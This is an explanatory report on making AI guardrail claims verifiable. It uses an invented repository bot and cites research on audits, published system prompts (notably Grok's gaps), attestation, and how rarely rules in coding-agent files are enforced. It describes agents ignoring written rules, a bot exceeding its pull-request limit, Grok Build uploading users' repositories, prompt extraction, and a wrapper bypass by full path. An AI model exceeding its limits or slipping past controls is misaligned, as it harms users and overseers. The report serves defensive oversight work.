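# Verifiable safety claims in public software projects: checking guardrails through code, tests and configuration

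## What makes a safety claim checkable

Software projects that build on AI models often describe their safeguards publicly. A project may state that its chatbot refuses certain requests, or that a filter screens each answer before a user sees it. Such a statement is a safety claim if it describes what the project's safeguards do and is specific enough that someone could show it to be false. Projects that develop in the open can let readers check their claims by publishing the rules, the code that applies them, the tests and the settings.

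Most users of AI services have no such option. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) considers people who use someone else's AI agent (a model that plans and acts through software tools) as an online service. These users often depend on the developer's account of the safeguards, and a negligent or malicious developer can skip a safeguard, misconfigure it or advertise it falsely.

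### An invented bot and its five claims

We use an invented example throughout. A public project keeps its code in an online repository that anyone can read. Users file issues (bug reports and questions), and an AI bot reads and answers each new one. The bot can also open pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a human maintainer accepts or rejects. The project makes five claims on its front page.

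1. The bot can change the repository only through declared operations.
2. It opens at most three pull requests per run.
3. It never reveals confidential information.
4. A content filter screens every reply.
5. The published safeguards are the ones running.

A guardrail is a mechanism around an AI model that limits or screens its inputs, outputs or actions. Examples are the content filter in claim 4 and a counter that stops the bot after three pull requests. The operator is whoever runs the deployed system and controls its settings, here the project's maintainers. A verifier is anyone outside the project who checks a claim without relying on the operator's word. The system prompt is the text an operator gives a model before the user's messages to direct its behaviour. The safety configuration consists of the files and settings that determine which guardrails are active and how strict they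 are. For the bot, it might include the limit of three pull requests, the filter's sensitivity and a switch that turns the filter off.

Someone with access only to the repository can partly check claims 1 and 2. For claim 1, they can look for the list of declared operations, read the code that carries them out, and check whether the bot holds any credential that would let it write to the repository another way. Claim 2 contains a number, so they can run the code and try to make it open a fourth pull request.

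A reader can also check Claim 4 by tracing every path a reply can take out of the program and checking whether the filter is on it. But the claim covers only whether the filter runs, so a filter that approved everything would satisfy it.

Claim 3 is much harder to test as worded, because the project has not defined "confidential" and "never" covers every issue that anyone might write. Even ten thousand harmless replies would not prove the claim, though one leaked password would refute it. Claim 5 is about a server that the stranger cannot see. The repository alone cannot settle it, because the operator could be running a different version from the published one.

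### Verifiable claims, 2020 to 2026

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether the organisations followed them. In response, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements on whose likely truth evidence and arguments can bear. Its sample claims show how much the wording matters. If a developer promises to follow the data usage protocols it has specified, a critic can compare its conduct with those protocols, but a promise to act in line with society's interests gives the critic almost nothing to check. Evidence for a verifiable claim only has to make it more or less likely, whereas formal verification, a branch of computer science, seeks mathematical proof that a technical claim holds.

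The 2020 report sorts the means of supporting such claims into three groups:

- Institutional mechanisms shape people's incentives and make their behaviour visible. Examples are third-party audits, red team exercises (in which people attack a system to find its flaws), bounties for reporting bias and safety problems, and the sharing of incidents.
- Software mechanisms give insight into a particular system. The report covers audit trails, which record how developers built and deployed a system, along with interpretability research and privacy-preserving machine learning.
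- Hardware mechanisms concern the physical machines. They include security features in chips, precise measurement of computing power, and computing resources for academics who want to check what industry says.

The bot could use all three kinds of mechanism. An outside reviewer would be an institutional mechanism, and a log of every operation would be a software mechanism. Attestation, a signed statement from protected hardware that identifies the code loaded there, would be a hardware mechanism.

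Brundage and colleagues also adopted a scheme from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. The claim is a statement about the system, the evidence is whatever supports it (a test result, a design document), and the argument, which is easy to leave out, explains why the evidence bears on the claim. For claim 2, the evidence might be a test in which the bot tries to open a fourth pull request and the software blocks it. The argument is that every pull request passes through the code under test. If the bot has a second way of opening pull requests, the test still passes even though the claim is false.

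The 2020 report concedes that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Six years later, a partly overlapping group was less hopeful about publication. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable AI systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have secure access to non-public information, and they grade audits on four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A small open project can publish most of what an auditor would ask for, but claim 3 runs into the same difficulty because the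 project cannot publish the secrets that the bot must keep.

### Fragile assurance

A claim can be falsifiable in principle and still have poor support. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe this condition as fragile assurance. On their definition a safety claim is fragile if either of two things holds:

- an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions; or
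- the structure of the evidence does not support the inference from that evidence to the claim.

Claim 5 is fragile in the first way as long as it rests on the operator's word. Claim 3 would be fragile in the second way if the project backed it with a thousand test replies that contained no leak. Anyone could rerun the test and get the same result, but that result would not show that a leak never happens.

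A fragile claim can still be true, and the bot may in fact keep every secret it holds. Seth and Sankarapu object to treating such a claim as better grounded than it is. They mainly criticise laws and policies that call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, which tests of its outward behaviour cannot supply. They regard behavioural tests as often adequate for narrower properties that a tester can break into parts. Claims 1 and 2 are narrower still, and ordinary software testing can check most of their content.

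### Four questions

A verifier of published safeguards can work through four questions in order.

1. Is the rule written down?
2. Does something enforce it?
3. Does the enforcement work when tested?
4. Is the tested version the one running?

The questions correspond to different kinds of object, which people easily confuse. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, distinguishes four of them. A governance objective is a goal, such as giving a system no more access than it needs. A technical control is a mechanism meant to serve that goal. A runtime guardrail is a control that allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action during operation. (This report uses "guardrail" more broadly, to include limits set beforehand, such as restricted credentials.) Assurance evidence consists of the logs, signed records and reports that show which controls exist, whether they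 ran and what effect they had. Koch observes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent lacks meaningful controls at runtime.

Some rules fail the second question as written. Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" is easy to enforce, because software can check the vendor against a list before the order exists and keep a signed trace of the decision. "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" is not easy to enforce, and Koch leaves it to careful design, periodic audits and human review. Enforceability depends mostly on whether the relevant facts can be observed before the action and whether the rule is precise. By that standard, claim 2 is a good candidate for enforcement, but claim 3 is a poor one until the project narrows it, for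 example to a rule that no reply may contain any string from a stored list of keys.

Even for claim 2, a yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. Suppose the system prompt tells the bot to open no more than three pull requests per run. Nothing enforces that limit, so the model may open a fourth anyway. The maintainers then add code that counts pull requests and refuses the fourth, but if the counter resets whenever the bot restarts after an error, a run with one crash can produce six. They fix this and add a test that crashes the bot halfway through a run, and the test passes. Even so, the operator's server may still be running last month's release, which lacks the fix, or taking its limit from a private settings file that sets it to 30.

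That last gap can open even when everyone acts in good faith, and it can reopen after a verifier has closed it. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it and as users change their behaviour. They recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. For the bot, a yes to the fourth question is therefore of little use without a version number and a date.

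### "This guardrail ran" and "this system is safe"

Claim 4 needs particular care because the project says only that a filter screens every reply, but readers may well conclude that the replies are safe.

Jin and colleagues built a system that uses attestation to prove to a user that a specific open-source guardrail ran when an agent produced a response, and they insist that nobody should interpret or advertise this as proof of safety. One guardrail they tested was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On examples from a public dataset of toxic conversations, it caught 54% of the unsafe items, and 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. A user could therefore have valid proof that this guardrail checked a message even though it had failed to flag the message as unsafe.

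Claim 4 could therefore be provably true of a bot that regularly posts harmful replies. The inference from "screened" to "safe" is fragile in Seth and Sankarapu's second sense. A project that wants readers to conclude anything about safety also has to state what the filter catches, on which material and at which setting, and give separate evidence for that claim.

### Safeguards asserted in prose

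Large AI companies make claims of this kind where the stakes are much higher. After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve of them published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how each company intends to manage catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

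The most relevant criteria here concern whether a company shows that its safeguards are sufficient. No company proved that its deployment measures, the safeguards against misuse such as filters and monitoring, met the thresholds it had set. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon shared the highest score, 25%, mostly for describing some process of testing or re-evaluation. Amazon scored 50% on containment, the security measures that guard a model against theft, because it uses formal methods to verify some of them. xAI stated that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", gave no detail, and scored 0% for its containment measures.

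The claims are hard to check partly because the companies set few thresholds that a safeguard could fail to meet. None scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues give as an example a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Vague verbs also make claims hard to check. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments. If a company says only that it may do something, nothing it does later can contradict the claim.

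The scores are limited evidence. They measure the frameworks against an aspirational standard, and the reviewers, who work for SaferAI, helped write one of the twelve, G42's, which scored 24%. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The main limit is that the scores cover only published text, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary summary of a model's properties and test results, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. The reviewers note that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with strong but undocumented safeguards from one that writes detailed commitments and does not keep them.

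## Deciding what to publish, and why

A project that wants outsiders to check its safeguards has to decide which files to publish. In May 2025, xAI chose to start publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok. Other projects about to do the same can learn from what happened to those prompts afterwards.

### Grok's prompts, from May 2025 to late 2026

Grok answers questions from users who tag it in posts on the social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had changed Grok's prompt on X without authorisation, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

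Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that in February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer replied that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help.

xAI already had a rule against changes of this kind. It put prompt changes through code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it takes effect. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the company admitted that someone had circumvented the review in May but did not disclose who. Nor did it explain how one person could get that much access unnoticed, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. NDTV (2025) wrote that the company blamed a "rogue employee", but in the posts it quotes only Grok uses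 that phrase, and a chatbot's account of its own malfunction is poor evidence.

xAI promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish the prompts on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Outsiders could not test the promise about checks, because xAI did not say what they would be. The promise to publish was specific enough that someone could find it false. Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification* quotes xAI as saying that the public could give feedback on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

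Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added two lines to Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, who traced a rightward shift in Grok's answers to the new wording. The same day, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

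Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who follows system prompts closely, named the two new lines as the likely cause of the problem in a post of 10 July (collected in *14 posts tagged “grok”*). xAI then gave a different explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said that an update to an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of old instructions back into use for 16 hours. The team removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered (a method called ablation) and blamed three lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

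Willison noted on 12 July that the line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. If xAI's account is right, everyone who had searched the repository for the cause was reading the wrong text. xAI had kept its promise about "every prompt change" for less than two months, although it might answer that it had changed code and not a prompt. Outsiders could not check xAI's account, because only xAI could see what had been running. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame any prompt, because other companies' models do not start producing Nazi content after a small change of wording.

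The repository was more useful a week later. Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. On 15 July xAI announced a fix and pointed to it on GitHub, where Willison (2025) found a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Readers could see what the company had changed, but they could not have predicted the fault from the earlier version. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, nothing in the official prompt had told Grok 4 to consult those views. Willison's explanation was that the model "knew" who owned xAI.

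The repository is still public but shows no sign of upkeep. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI. Its list of GitHub repositories shows the date 18 November 2025 for the Grok prompts and 10 September 2026 for three other repositories. The company released a new flagship model on 12 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). It seems unlikely that one prompt has stayed in use unchanged since November 2025, because the company rewrote its prompts several times in July 2025 alone. A careful reader would therefore treat the files only as a record of 2025.

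### What a published prompt leaves out

The record was good enough to support an experiment on the period it covers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters applied xAI's past prompts to Grok through its API (the interface through which other programs use a model) and put 41 political questions to each version. By the version of 11 July 2025, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version sold to businesses without the editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is fair evidence that the prompts caused the slant. An experiment like this needs the exact wording and date of each version. Reporters could therefore test the instructions that xAI blamed for 8 July only if they obtained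 them from somewhere other than the repository.

Several other things can be missing from a published prompt, even if the operator is honest.

The Grok files are templates written in a language called Jinja. A template has fixed text and named slots that a program fills each time it builds a prompt, and it can also include passages that appear only under certain conditions. In December 2024 Willison relayed a security researcher's finding that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. An attacker could therefore write a hidden instruction that took effect only for readers with a particular name. Slots like these make the prompt different for each user, so no published file contains every version.

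Suppose the invented bot's template ends with a slot for "notes from the maintainers". An outside reader can see the slot but can't tell whether it is empty or holds an instruction to skip the filter for paying sponsors. The project can reduce this uncertainty by listing the source and possible values of each slot's text, and by publishing a complete sample prompt with made-up values.

404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for a set of characters, including one told to behave as "a crazy conspiracist". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found five kinds of prompt in xAI's repository in November 2025, and these character instructions were not among them. A reader who had only the repository would not have known that they existed. A short inventory of which products and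 features the files cover, and which they leave out, would take almost no effort to write.

**Server-side settings.** The Russian-language article *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026) describes what a researcher known as Cereblab found in July 2026 when examining Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. The tool was copying users' entire code repositories, including their histories, to xAI's cloud storage. In a test on a 12 GB repository, it sent about 192 KB to the model and uploaded 5.1 GB to the cloud storage. Turning off "Improve the model" did not stop the uploads. They stopped a few hours after Cereblab published, without a new software release, because xAI's server had begun sending the tool a setting that disabled them. The tool's source code alone therefore could not have shown whether uploads were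 on or off.

xAI published the source code on 15 July 2026, about 844,530 lines of it. According to The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach*, remnants of the upload function are still there, disabled. The company released everything as a single commit (one recorded change), so, as Willison regretted, nobody can see how the code developed. In particular, readers cannot find out when the upload function came in or whether anyone objected.

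Even a repository with none of these gaps would leave the bot's fifth claim open, since nothing in it proves what is deployed.

### What other companies publish

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude web and mobile apps in August 2024 and committed to logging changes to them, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. Neowin later wrongly called xAI the first frontier AI company to make its system prompts public. Anthropic's published prompts do not cover the API, and they omit the descriptions of the model's tools. That omission matters to a verifier because tools determine what a model can do besides produce text.

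By November 2025 the institute had counted one to three updates for each current Claude model and found no published system prompts for the main products of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026, in a post collected in his *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison described Anthropic as the only major laboratory that published the prompts of its chat products. He had a coding agent split Anthropic's page into separate files with what he called fake commit dates to browse the differences between versions, and used them to describe what had changed between the Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 prompts. His archive makes the prompts easier to read, but Anthropic's own page is still the evidence for what the prompt was at any time.

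OpenAI's practice varies by product. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, without supplying it, and got the right answer, so the model was evidently receiving text he had not written and could not see. But he could read and quote the base instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including a rule never to mention goblins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. Anthropic, by contrast, published its chat prompts, but its coding agent was closed source when Willison compared such tools in December 2025. A claim that a company is "transparent about its prompts" therefore means little unless it names the product.

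OpenAI has also published safety rules for other developers to use. Techzine's *OpenAI launches tools to help develop safer apps* describes OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack, which covers subjects such as violence, sexual content, harmful beauty ideals and dangerous challenges. OpenAI worded the policies as prompts, so developers can give them directly to gpt-oss-safeguard, its open safety model, or to another model. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped develop the pack. OpenAI presents it as a minimum and acknowledges that it is not a complete solution. The pack shows which rules OpenAI recommends to developers of apps for teenagers, but not whether ChatGPT applies the same ones.

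The closest real example to the invented bot comes from GitLab, whose platform hosts software projects. GitLab (2026) has published the source code of its AI Gateway, the service through which its products reach AI features, and the workflow configurations of agents that write code, review it and check it for security problems. It also documents how someone could attack its agents and which controls apply in each environment. GitLab says each agent has an explicit identity, restricted tools and permissions, and actions that others can audit. This description comes from the company's own announcement that it had joined an industry alliance for open AI security, but readers can check it against the code. The published material includes the layer that would determine whether a claim like the bot's first one, that it acts only through declared operations, is true.

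The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of 30 AI agents. Developers publish an agent-specific safety document for only four of them. Twenty-five have no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 have no data from outside testers.

### Reasons to publish

The usual argument for publishing a prompt is that outsiders can review it, and Grok's case partly supports this. Journalists and researchers noticed the July wording within days and tied it to the change in Grok's answers. But they were reviewing instructions already in use, and xAI had only invited feedback on its changes. An open software project can get review before release because its changes already go through pull requests. If the invented bot's maintainers leave each proposed change to the prompt open for a week before accepting it, outsiders can object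 before anyone uses the new version.

A dated record is useful even to people who never comment. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 included a line saying that Claude can insist on kindness from a user who insults it. Willison could report that Anthropic added the same line to two other models' prompts on 19 November 2025, so anyone who had noticed a change in those models' manner that week had a possible explanation. If the bot opens seven pull requests one afternoon, a user can look up in the equivalent record what the limit was that day and who last changed it.

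Publication also allows comparison between versions of one product and between projects. The Future of Life Institute could compare Anthropic and xAI in some detail but could write only a line each on most of the others. Published material can also be reused, which is the main purpose of OpenAI's teen policies. xAI released its Grok prompts under the GNU Affero General Public License, which lets anyone use and adapt them if they share their own versions on the same terms. A small project is often better off borrowing a policy that specialists have worked on than writing its own, provided somebody tests it in its new setting.

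The reason for publishing that bears most directly on safety claims is that people can hold a project to what it has published. Willison could show that xAI's record was incomplete only because xAI had promised a record and kept one. Nobody could make the same criticism of the companies that had published nothing. This is a little unfair to companies that try to keep a public record, and it may discourage some of them. But a record with a visible gap is more useful to a verifier than no record, because the gap shows where to ask questions.

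### Costs

A project may want to keep some material secret because it sells that material or gains an advantage from it. This reason is weaker for prompts than for code, since users often manage to extract prompts. In July 2025 Willison obtained the instructions behind ChatGPT's study mode by asking for them in several ways and getting the same text each time. But extraction does not help a verifier much. When a user tried it on Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, Willison could not tell whether the model was hiding its prompt, displaying it badly or repeating the ordinary Grok 4 prompt from a web search. A company that keeps its prompt secret may therefore fail to hide it from competitors and still leave verifiers without a reliable text. Where secrecy does matter, the project can show the material to a few people under conditions. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for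 general-purpose AI similarly agree to include the system prompt in a report to the regulator.

Accidental disclosure is a more serious danger for small projects. A repository normally keeps every earlier version of every file, so a password that a developer saved by mistake and deleted the next day can still be found. Cereblab's experiment with Grok Build illustrates how easily secrets leak. The tool uploaded an archive containing an unmasked dummy key that had been placed in a settings file as bait. Before making a repository public, maintainers should search its whole history for keys and replace any they find, since deleting a key does not help once someone may have copied it. To avoid the danger, they could instead release the current files without the history, as xAI did with Grok Build, but they would lose the dated record.

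Published files also need upkeep, and neglecting them does more harm than neglecting most documentation. Willison blamed xAI's gap in July 2025 on a manual process and urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. For the bot, it would be even simpler for the server to load its prompt and limits directly from the public repository when it starts, so that there is no second copy to become outdated. A private settings file that overrides the public one would undo this, so the project should either do without one or state which values it can change.

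Finally, some readers will take publication as proof. xAI presented its repository as a way to strengthen trust in Grok, and a user who saw the July files could reasonably have believed that they contained all of the bot's instructions. A project can mostly address this by stating beside the files which version and date they correspond to, what they leave out, and that readers have only the operator's word that they are in use. Publishing safeguards may also help people who want to get around them, which is a reason to choose the published details carefully.

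### What the bot's project should publish

To decide what to publish, the invented project can list what a stranger would need to find out whether each of its five claims is false. Most of that material is harmless to publish, except for anything that would give someone access, expose a user, or spoil a test.

| Material | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: the system prompt, the list of declared operations, the definition of "confidential" | Publish | Nobody can judge claims 1 and 3 without them, and users could probably extract the prompt anyway. The project should add a sample prompt with every slot filled in. |
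| Enforcement code: the operations, the pull request counter, the call to the filter | Publish | Claims 1, 2 and 4 are about what this code does. A reader has to be able to look for a second route around it. |
| Tests | Publish in part | Readers need to rerun the tests and see what they leave out. The maintainers keep back a small set of attack messages, so that they can tell whether the filter works on examples that nobody has tuned it to. Test files contain only made-up secrets. |
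| Thresholds: the limit of three, the filter's sensitivity | Publish | The limit is part of claim 2, and a figure for what the filter catches means little without its setting. The exact setting may help someone word a message to slip past, a cost that the project accepts. |
| Logs | Publish in part | Times, operations, counts and version numbers let outsiders check claims 1 and 2 against real runs. The text of blocked replies stays private, because it may contain the very secrets that the filter caught. |
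| Credentials: passwords, access keys | Withhold | Anyone who has a key can act as the bot. Claim 1 depends on what each key permits, so the project publishes a list of keys by name with their permissions. |

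## Telling an instruction from an enforced control

The invented project publishes two kinds of rules. Instructions are written in ordinary language for the model to read, and it may or may not follow them. Enforced controls are rules that software outside the model applies whatever the model outputs. The wording may be almost the same in both. For example, to stop an AI agent from running `npm publish`, which releases a JavaScript package to the public, a maintainer can write "never run npm publish" in a file that the agent reads, or list the command under "deny" in the agent's permission settings.

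The two rules differ in what happens when the model goes wrong. An agent consists of a model and a program, often called a harness, that carries out the actions the model proposes. The harness puts the written sentence into the model's prompt, where it is one of many influences on what the model does. If the model proposes the command anyway, the sentence doesn't stop the harness from running it. With a deny rule, the harness compares each proposed command with the rule and refuses any that match. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, so it also applies to commands that nobody thought to list. A verifier can therefore ask of any published rule what would stop the action if the model attempted it, and the rule is an instruction if the only answer is the model's own judgement.

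### AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

Public projects mostly keep their instructions for coding agents in AGENTS.md, an open format that many agents support, or in CLAUDE.md, the file for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most harnesses the agent adds the file to the prompt when a session starts and keeps it there throughout. The invented bot's system prompt works in much the same way.

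*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census from October 2026, found at least one of the two files in 6,006 (26.3%) of 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in thirteen programming languages. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), the share was 59.6%.

Nearly all of these projects (98.2%) give their agents at least one rule. The rules most often concern code conventions (74.4% of projects), building and delivering the software (72.6%) and how the agent should work (67.3%). Security is less common. After correcting for labelling errors, Zarzycki estimates that 28% of the files have security content. Most projects (77.8%) prohibit something, but 74.0% of all directives come without a reason. The figures on content are less reliable than those on adoption because language models did the labelling. When Zarzycki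 labelled 60 statements himself without seeing the models' answers, he agreed with them on the subject area only 43–50% of the time.

An agent may not even read the file that contains a rule. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026, and does so only when there is no CLAUDE.md. Before then, a rule written only in AGENTS.md did not reach Claude Code unless the project imported the file some other way.

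Even when the agent loads the file, it may not follow the rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two codebases. The rule, too simple to misunderstand, was to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions without the instruction, and in roughly 55–68% of functions with it in most settings. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 82%, but it ran on a different version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings, so the improvement may not be due to the model.

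McMillan also varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule, but none of these had a detectable effect. Compliance depended much more on the coding task, ranging from 45.1% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar to 84.4% when it built a button. A formatting comment is a weak stand-in for a safety rule, which a model may follow more reliably, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. Still, the experiment shows that a maintainer cannot assume an agent will follow a clear, prominent rule every time. A rate of two in three may be tolerable for a style convention, but a claim that an agent "never" does something needs stronger support than a written instruction.

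### How many security rules have a control behind them

Dos Santos and colleagues detected instructions in 62 of 100 popular repositories that restated what automatic code checkers already enforced. They count this as a fault because it wastes space in the prompt. Because of this duplication, a reader also can't tell from an instruction's wording alone whether anything enforces it.

*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often Claude Code has a built-in control that could enforce a security rule in a CLAUDE.md file. Yan collected 481 public files in August 2026, split them into lines or sentences, and kept the 4,661 segments containing words such as "must", "never", "only" or "do not". A language model judged 870 of these to be security rules, meaning that breaking them could expose data, bypass an approval or cause similar harm. It found a matching control for 144 of them,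 or 16.6%.

The result depends on what counts as a match. Under Yan's definition, a control matches a rule only if it applies to the same action and target, under the same condition, and requires approval from the same person. A control that works only by also blocking many safe actions does not count. "Commit and push only when asked" has a match, because Claude Code can require approval before the command runs. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" has none, because the permission system can detect the command but not whether a release is under way. It could ask for approval every time or block the command altogether, but neither would match the maintainer's rule.

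Two security practitioners checked 180 sampled segments without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The sample included 60 from each of three groups: segments the model had judged unrelated to security, security rules without a match, and security rules with one. Yan weighted the groups by their real sizes. After disagreements were settled under the strict definition, the estimate fell to 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6–6.7%). One annotator's looser reading, which accepted any control able to target the right command, path or domain, gave 14.3%. Yan therefore reports a range of about 4 to 16% and treats 4.4% as the main result.

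The two annotators agreed on 111 of the 115 matching decisions for segments that both considered security rules, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the low figure. But both followed the same written guide, and a different definition of a match would give a different number. The model's 16.6% was too high mainly because the model counted a match wherever a permission rule could block some command or path mentioned in the sentence, even if the rule could not express the full condition.

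Claude Code's permission rules can enforce the instruction "Do not run rails credentials" but not "Never commit secrets or tokens". Permission rules can match commands and file paths, so a deny rule can block the first instruction's command, which comes from Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. They cannot detect a password in a commit, so a project has to add a tool such as a secret scanner to enforce the second instruction. The first instruction is easier to enforce because it is narrower, but it also protects less. Blocking one command does not stop an agent from getting the same credentials another way.

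Several limits apply to Yan's figures:

- GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, so the files are not a random sample. More than half of the repositories had no stars.
- The search for rule words found only 66.3% of the security rules in 50 files that an annotator read in full. The missed rules may have controls more or less often than the others.
- The study covers one product at one date. On a second collection of files for the same product, the model's estimate was 25.1% instead of 16.6%, and nobody checked those labels by hand.
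- Yan tested whether a suitable control exists. A project may never have switched it on, and it may not work reliably.

The study also leaves out hooks, which are scripts that developers write to run before or after an agent's actions. A hook that applies a fixed check is an enforced control in this report's sense, so a rule without a built-in match can still be enforceable. The model classified about half of the 870 rules (51.3%) as checkable with added code, 20.8% as needing open-ended judgement and 11.4% as depending on information unavailable to the software. No human checked those categories, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that much of the gap comes from checks that nobody has written yet.

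Yan describes CLAUDE.md as a "write-only" channel. A programmer who makes a mistake in code usually gets an error message or a failed test, but a maintainer who writes an unenforceable security rule gets no response. Yan suggests that agent products show beside each rule whether a control enforces it. A public project can do this by hand for its own rules by linking each one to the setting or code that enforces it, or labeling it "instruction" if nothing does.

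### Tools that turn prose into checks

Several researchers have tried to close the gap by having a language model translate written rules into something that software can enforce.

ContextCov (Sharma, 2026), a tool for files like AGENTS.md, first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. The tool then generates a check suited to the rule. For banned commands, it places a small wrapper script in front of the real program to block them. For coding style and software structure, it analyses the code itself. Rules that depend on intent go to a second language model, which can only issue warnings.

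Sharma tested the tool on 300 programming tasks from 12 Python projects. With ContextCov, 88.3% of the agent's final changes broke none of the checked rules, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had the instruction file. When another model reviewed the work and gave written feedback instead, the figure was 50.3%. The comparison somewhat favours ContextCov, because its agent had received up to five rounds of feedback from the same checks that scored the results. It still shows that precise error messages help an agent comply. The stricter checks did not reduce the share of tasks solved, which was 57.3% with ContextCov and 53.0% with the file alone.

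The translation is imperfect. People reviewed 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in existing code and judged 82.8% to be real, so about one in six was a false alarm. Some false alarms result from a deliberate choice to interpret ambiguous rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm" leads the tool to block three rival package managers throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma also warns that ContextCov is not a security sandbox. It is meant for well-intentioned agents that make mistakes, in repositories where nobody has planted hostile material. An agent that called a program by its full file path would bypass the wrapper script.

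*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates written access rules, such as "nurses may read prescriptions", into the policy language Rego. A separate program, Open Policy Agent, then applies the Rego rules to each request. The tool accepted 389 of 485 statements as clear enough to translate, and 371 of those became policies that compiled. The published success rate of 95.3% covers only the accepted statements, and the rate falls to 76% when all 485 are counted.

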